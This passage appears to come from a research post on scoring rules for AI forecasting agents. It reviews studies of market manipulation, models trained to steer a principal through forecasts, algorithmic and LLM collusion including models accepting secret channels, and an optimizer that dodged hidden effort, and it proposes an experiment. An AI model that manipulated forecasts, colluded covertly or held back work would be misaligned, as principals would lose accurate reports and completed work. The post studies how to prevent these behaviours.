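They measured the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. After Polymarket began offering such contracts, the imbalance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period, relative to the rest of the period, was 50% larger than before. About a tenth of the price change in those seconds reversed in the next ten, as we would expect if some traders were pushing the price instead of reacting to news. When the odds were still close to even with ten seconds left, the final burst of one-sided trading was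 nearly four times as large as in other contracts, and about a quarter of the price change reversed.

The traders often pushed toward the less likely result. Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of contracts with the largest final bursts as manipulated. About half of those bursts went against the side the market favored, even when the market price implied at least a 90% chance for that side. Such heavy favorites lost 34% of the contracts with bursts against them, but only 1% of the other contracts. A large late purchase would help the underdog whatever the buyer's motive, so this comparison alone doesn't prove manipulation. But it fits the incentive to make others' forecasts wrong, which agents have under zero-sum scoring when they can act in secret.

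The amount of money involved is less certain. In the November 2026 version of the paper, 821 traders gained $8.2 million from the manipulated contracts, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. SMU, the Singapore university where one of the authors works, gives an estimate of about $1.28 million. The larger figure probably includes some gains from luck, because Dai and colleagues counted as a manipulator anyone who traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 from them. These traders roughly broke even in other contracts, but a group of lucky traders would have too.

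Changing the contract gives better evidence. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract raised the final imbalance by only 7%, and the price didn't reverse afterward. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over the last minute, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The increase in the final imbalance fell from 30% just before the change to 13% after it, and the bursts were no longer concentrated in undecided contracts.

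People will therefore change an outcome to win a bet on it when doing so is cheap enough. But each of these traders could act alone and profited from other traders, so the finding may not carry over to agents working as a team. Averaging, the remedy for traders, may not carry over either. It works because a trader can afford to push the price only briefly, whereas an agent that leaves out its half of a program affects every test of that program.

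### Forecasters trained to be accurate

Hudson tested whether training can teach a model to manipulate a principal through its forecasts. In the simulation, eight variables described each situation, and the principal had eight actions, each of which could lead to any of eight outcomes. A neural network with random weights set the true probabilities of the outcomes. The model forecast the outcome of every action, and the principal usually favored actions with attractive forecasts. Hudson scored the model on its forecast for the action taken and included the effect of its forecasts on the principal's choice in the training signal.

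With ordinary training, the model learned to steer the principal toward predictable actions. It became very accurate about the actions the principal took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's utility stopped improving at about the same time. The problem was self-reinforcing, because once the model's forecast for an action was poor, it could score better by steering the principal away from that action than by correcting the forecast. Under zero-sum training, both overall accuracy and the principal's utility kept rising.

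A second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson tried removing the part of the training signal that passed through the principal's choice, which is like training only on historical data. Training the model against an identical copy of itself worked about equally well, as expected, since the two methods change the model in nearly the same way. Training two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other removed the manipulation faster and more completely. Hudson guesses that this is because the principal tried a wider range of actions. The results didn't change much with the Brier score, with more than two agents, or with a principal that averaged the forecasts.

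These experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate when its training directly shows it how. Developers wouldn't normally include that signal, but Hudson describes other routes to the same behavior, which the experiments don't test. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Developers might unintentionally select manipulators by repeatedly keeping the models that score best. A model trained only on past events might keep aiming for accuracy once it could influence new ones.

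They also leave out hidden action, because the models only report. In the two-agent project, zero-sum training could remove every false forecast and still leave each agent working only half the time.

### Coordination without threats

Economists have studied how pricing algorithms learn to collude. In an influential experiment by Calvano and colleagues, simulated firms learned by trial and error to charge high prices. When the experimenters forced one firm to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to punish cheating.

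Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms and reached a different conclusion. On a scale from 0 for the competitive price to 1 for the monopoly price, the pairs averaged about 0.67. They then stopped the learning and tested what the firms would do in unfamiliar situations:

- When one firm was made to *raise* its price, its rival still responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
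- Against a scripted rival that would have kept prices high until someone undercut it, 77% of the firms undercut it within four periods.
- A one-period price cut would have lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible plan for deviating would have raised a firm's profit by 17.5% on average.

In all but one pair, at least one firm could have done better by deviating, so the high prices were almost never a Nash equilibrium. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4%. They suggest, but do not prove, that the high prices were instead a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each firm's expectations fit everything it observes, but it never tries the choices that would prove its other expectations wrong.

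Forecasting agents could collude more stably than these firms. If both agents in the two-agent project hold back under individual scoring, neither can gain by deviating, so their collusion doesn't depend on their failing to try better options.

It should also be easier to learn, because the two agents have only two actions each and certain failure always calls for the same forecast. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso allowed 200 possible prices instead of 15, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 because the firms had far more combinations to explore.

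Changing partners is also less likely to help. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched firms from different training runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, because each pair had learned its own pattern of responses. But an agent that has learned to hold back and forecast 0% would coordinate perfectly with an agent from another training run that had learned the same. Even among the firms, the benefit may not last, since Calvano and colleagues found that rematched firms partly restored their high prices if they kept learning.

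A self-confirming equilibrium could in theory help the principal, because agents that had always worked might never discover that they score higher by failing together. But agents that learn by trial and error sometimes choose at random. If an agent's partner holds back by chance in more than one project in 14, the agent scores better by holding back too. An agent that picks a random action 20% of the time would hold back in 10% of projects, which is often enough for its partner to score better by holding back.

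### What language models do with the opportunity

Language models may respond to an opportunity to collude differently from algorithms that start with no learned behavior. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret advantage in two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game. In the other, players gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean. A model could accept a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The models were told that this was unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty.

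Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused them. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Claude had also refused similar tools that were openly available to every player, so its refusals weren't specifically about unfairness.

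The instructions changed how some models behaved. Without an explicit instruction to maximize survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, although it still always accepted the channel.

These results measure willingness to collude better than the ability to do it. Zeng and Rudzicz tested tool use in only four small models, and the card game's hints included not challenging one's partner. Many alliances also never formed, because models such as GPT-4.1 often chose Claude as their partner and Claude refused. Forecasting agents wouldn't need an offer, a channel or a partner's consent to coordinate. Their task would probably read like an ordinary request to do some work and estimate its chances of success, which is closer to the neutral wording that the cautious models accepted.

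A model that is willing to collude may not consistently follow its incentives. In Malenfant's text game, Fable 5 almost always paid to help another agent, even at a loss, when its partners were scripted so that its help was certain to be useful. In the full game, where the other agent was also a model, Fable 5 helped in 56% of cases when there was no fee and in 6% when the fee was 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol helped in 99% of cases at that same fee. A test of one simplified choice may therefore poorly predict what a model will do in a complete task.

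Malenfant also used a program that rewrote the models' instructions to raise the team's score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents paying to uncover a hazard fell from 51% to 0.3%. The hidden hazard was always the option that looked most valuable, so the agents could avoid it without uncovering it. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he made the least valuable option the hazard, it fell to zero.

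The optimizer found a way to guarantee a result without the hidden effort. That was harmless in the original game because the guaranteed result was success. In the two-agent project, the agents can guarantee only failure, and individual scoring would reward an optimizer for finding that outcome. Malenfant's agents had no forecasts to score, so his experiments don't show whether an optimizer would find it.

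### How models reason about their copies

Zero-sum scoring between copies rewards honesty only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed, as causal decision theory recommends. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* tests whether training can change how a model reasons about this.

The model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, played against copies of itself. Each player received 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it received 2 points and the other lost 1. A player that expects its copy to match its choice should cooperate, while one that treats the copy's choice as fixed should defect.

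For each prompt, the experimenters collected 16 attempts and calculated each one's average score against the other 15. They then reinforced the attempts that beat the group's average. If eight attempts cooperated and eight defected, for example, the defectors would average about 1.07 points and the cooperators about −0.07. Defectors always score higher than cooperators in the same group, even though a group of cooperators scores higher than a group of defectors.

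Kimi learned to defect, and its answers about decision theory also changed. When asked directly, it became 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers switched from favoring only evidential decision theory, the main rival of causal decision theory, to favoring only causal decision theory, while two switched the other way.

This is encouraging for zero-sum scoring, because training copies against each other might itself teach them the reasoning the design requires. But the experimenters chose an artificial game in which the effect would be easy to observe. They expect the pressure to be weaker in more general training, and think developers might be able to override it.

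Some leading models currently lean the other way. When the experimenters asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, each chose *functional decision theory* in all 100 samples. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every copy that reasons the same way. A model that acted on this view might have no reason to forecast honestly against its copy. However, a model's answers about decision theory may not predict how it forecasts.

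Causal reasoning can be worse for the principal under some designs. Suppose the two-agent project uses individual scoring with a success bonus of 0.40. Copies that expect to match each other would work, because that bonus gives them a higher reward if both work than if both fail. Copies that treat each other's choices as fixed would work only if each thought the other was more than 36% likely to work. Training that made copies honest under one design could therefore leave them stuck in mutual failure under another.

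### A direct test with the two-agent project

The two-agent project would work as a simple experiment. Two language models would each privately choose whether to complete their half of a task, then forecast whether the whole task would succeed. The experimenter would draw the result at random using the project's probabilities and pay the models according to the scoring rule. Unlike the principal, the experimenter would see every choice. Working and holding back should require equally long answers, so that a model has no reason to hold back to save effort.

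The experiment would need two controls. Paying a flat fee would show how often each model works when its pay doesn't depend on its forecast. Fixing the chance of success would show whether the agents forecast honestly when they can't influence the result. As in Malenfant's study, the experimenter should also ask the models about the payoffs, to separate those that can't identify the incentive from those that can but don't respond to it.

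The agents' forecasts would help explain why they hold back. An agent that holds back and forecasts 0% expects its partner to hold back too, as it would if they were colluding. If it forecasts 35% instead, it expects its partner to work, so it may only be free-riding.

Varying the success bonus would distinguish the scoring rules:

| Bonus for success | Individual scoring: how sure an agent must be that its partner will work | Zero-sum scoring: how often each agent works in equilibrium |
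|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.14 | 73% | 70% |
| 0.28 | 53% | 90% |
| 0.35 | 43% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 100% |

The experimenter could first test the models as they are and then train them on their payments. Suppose the bonus is 0.14 and the model trains against copies of itself. Under individual scoring, a model that initially works 80% of the time should learn to always work, while one that initially works 60% of the time should learn to never work. Under zero-sum scoring, both should end up working about 70% of the time, although they might swing above and below that rate as each agent adapts to its partner's forecasts. With 400 independent choices in each condition, the standard error would be at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

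Training methods like the one used on Kimi subtract the group's average score, but this doesn't have the same effect as zero-sum scoring. Under zero-sum scoring, the agents forecast the same event, so its predictability cancels out. In training, different attempts can belong to different projects, some more predictable than others. If a model works half the time under individual scoring without a bonus, its attempts average 0.751 when it works and 0.856 when it holds back. Subtracting the average doesn't change that difference, so training would still reinforce holding back.

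After training, the experimenter should pair agents from separate training runs. If these agents still failed together, their collusion wouldn't depend on habits specific to one pair, as the pricing algorithms' collusion did.

A second version of the experiment would score the agents individually, without a bonus, and require both halves of the task for success, so either agent could guarantee failure alone. If trained models held back in this version but kept working in the original, difficulty coordinating would explain why they hadn't held back there. If they worked in both, something other than the scoring would be driving their choices.
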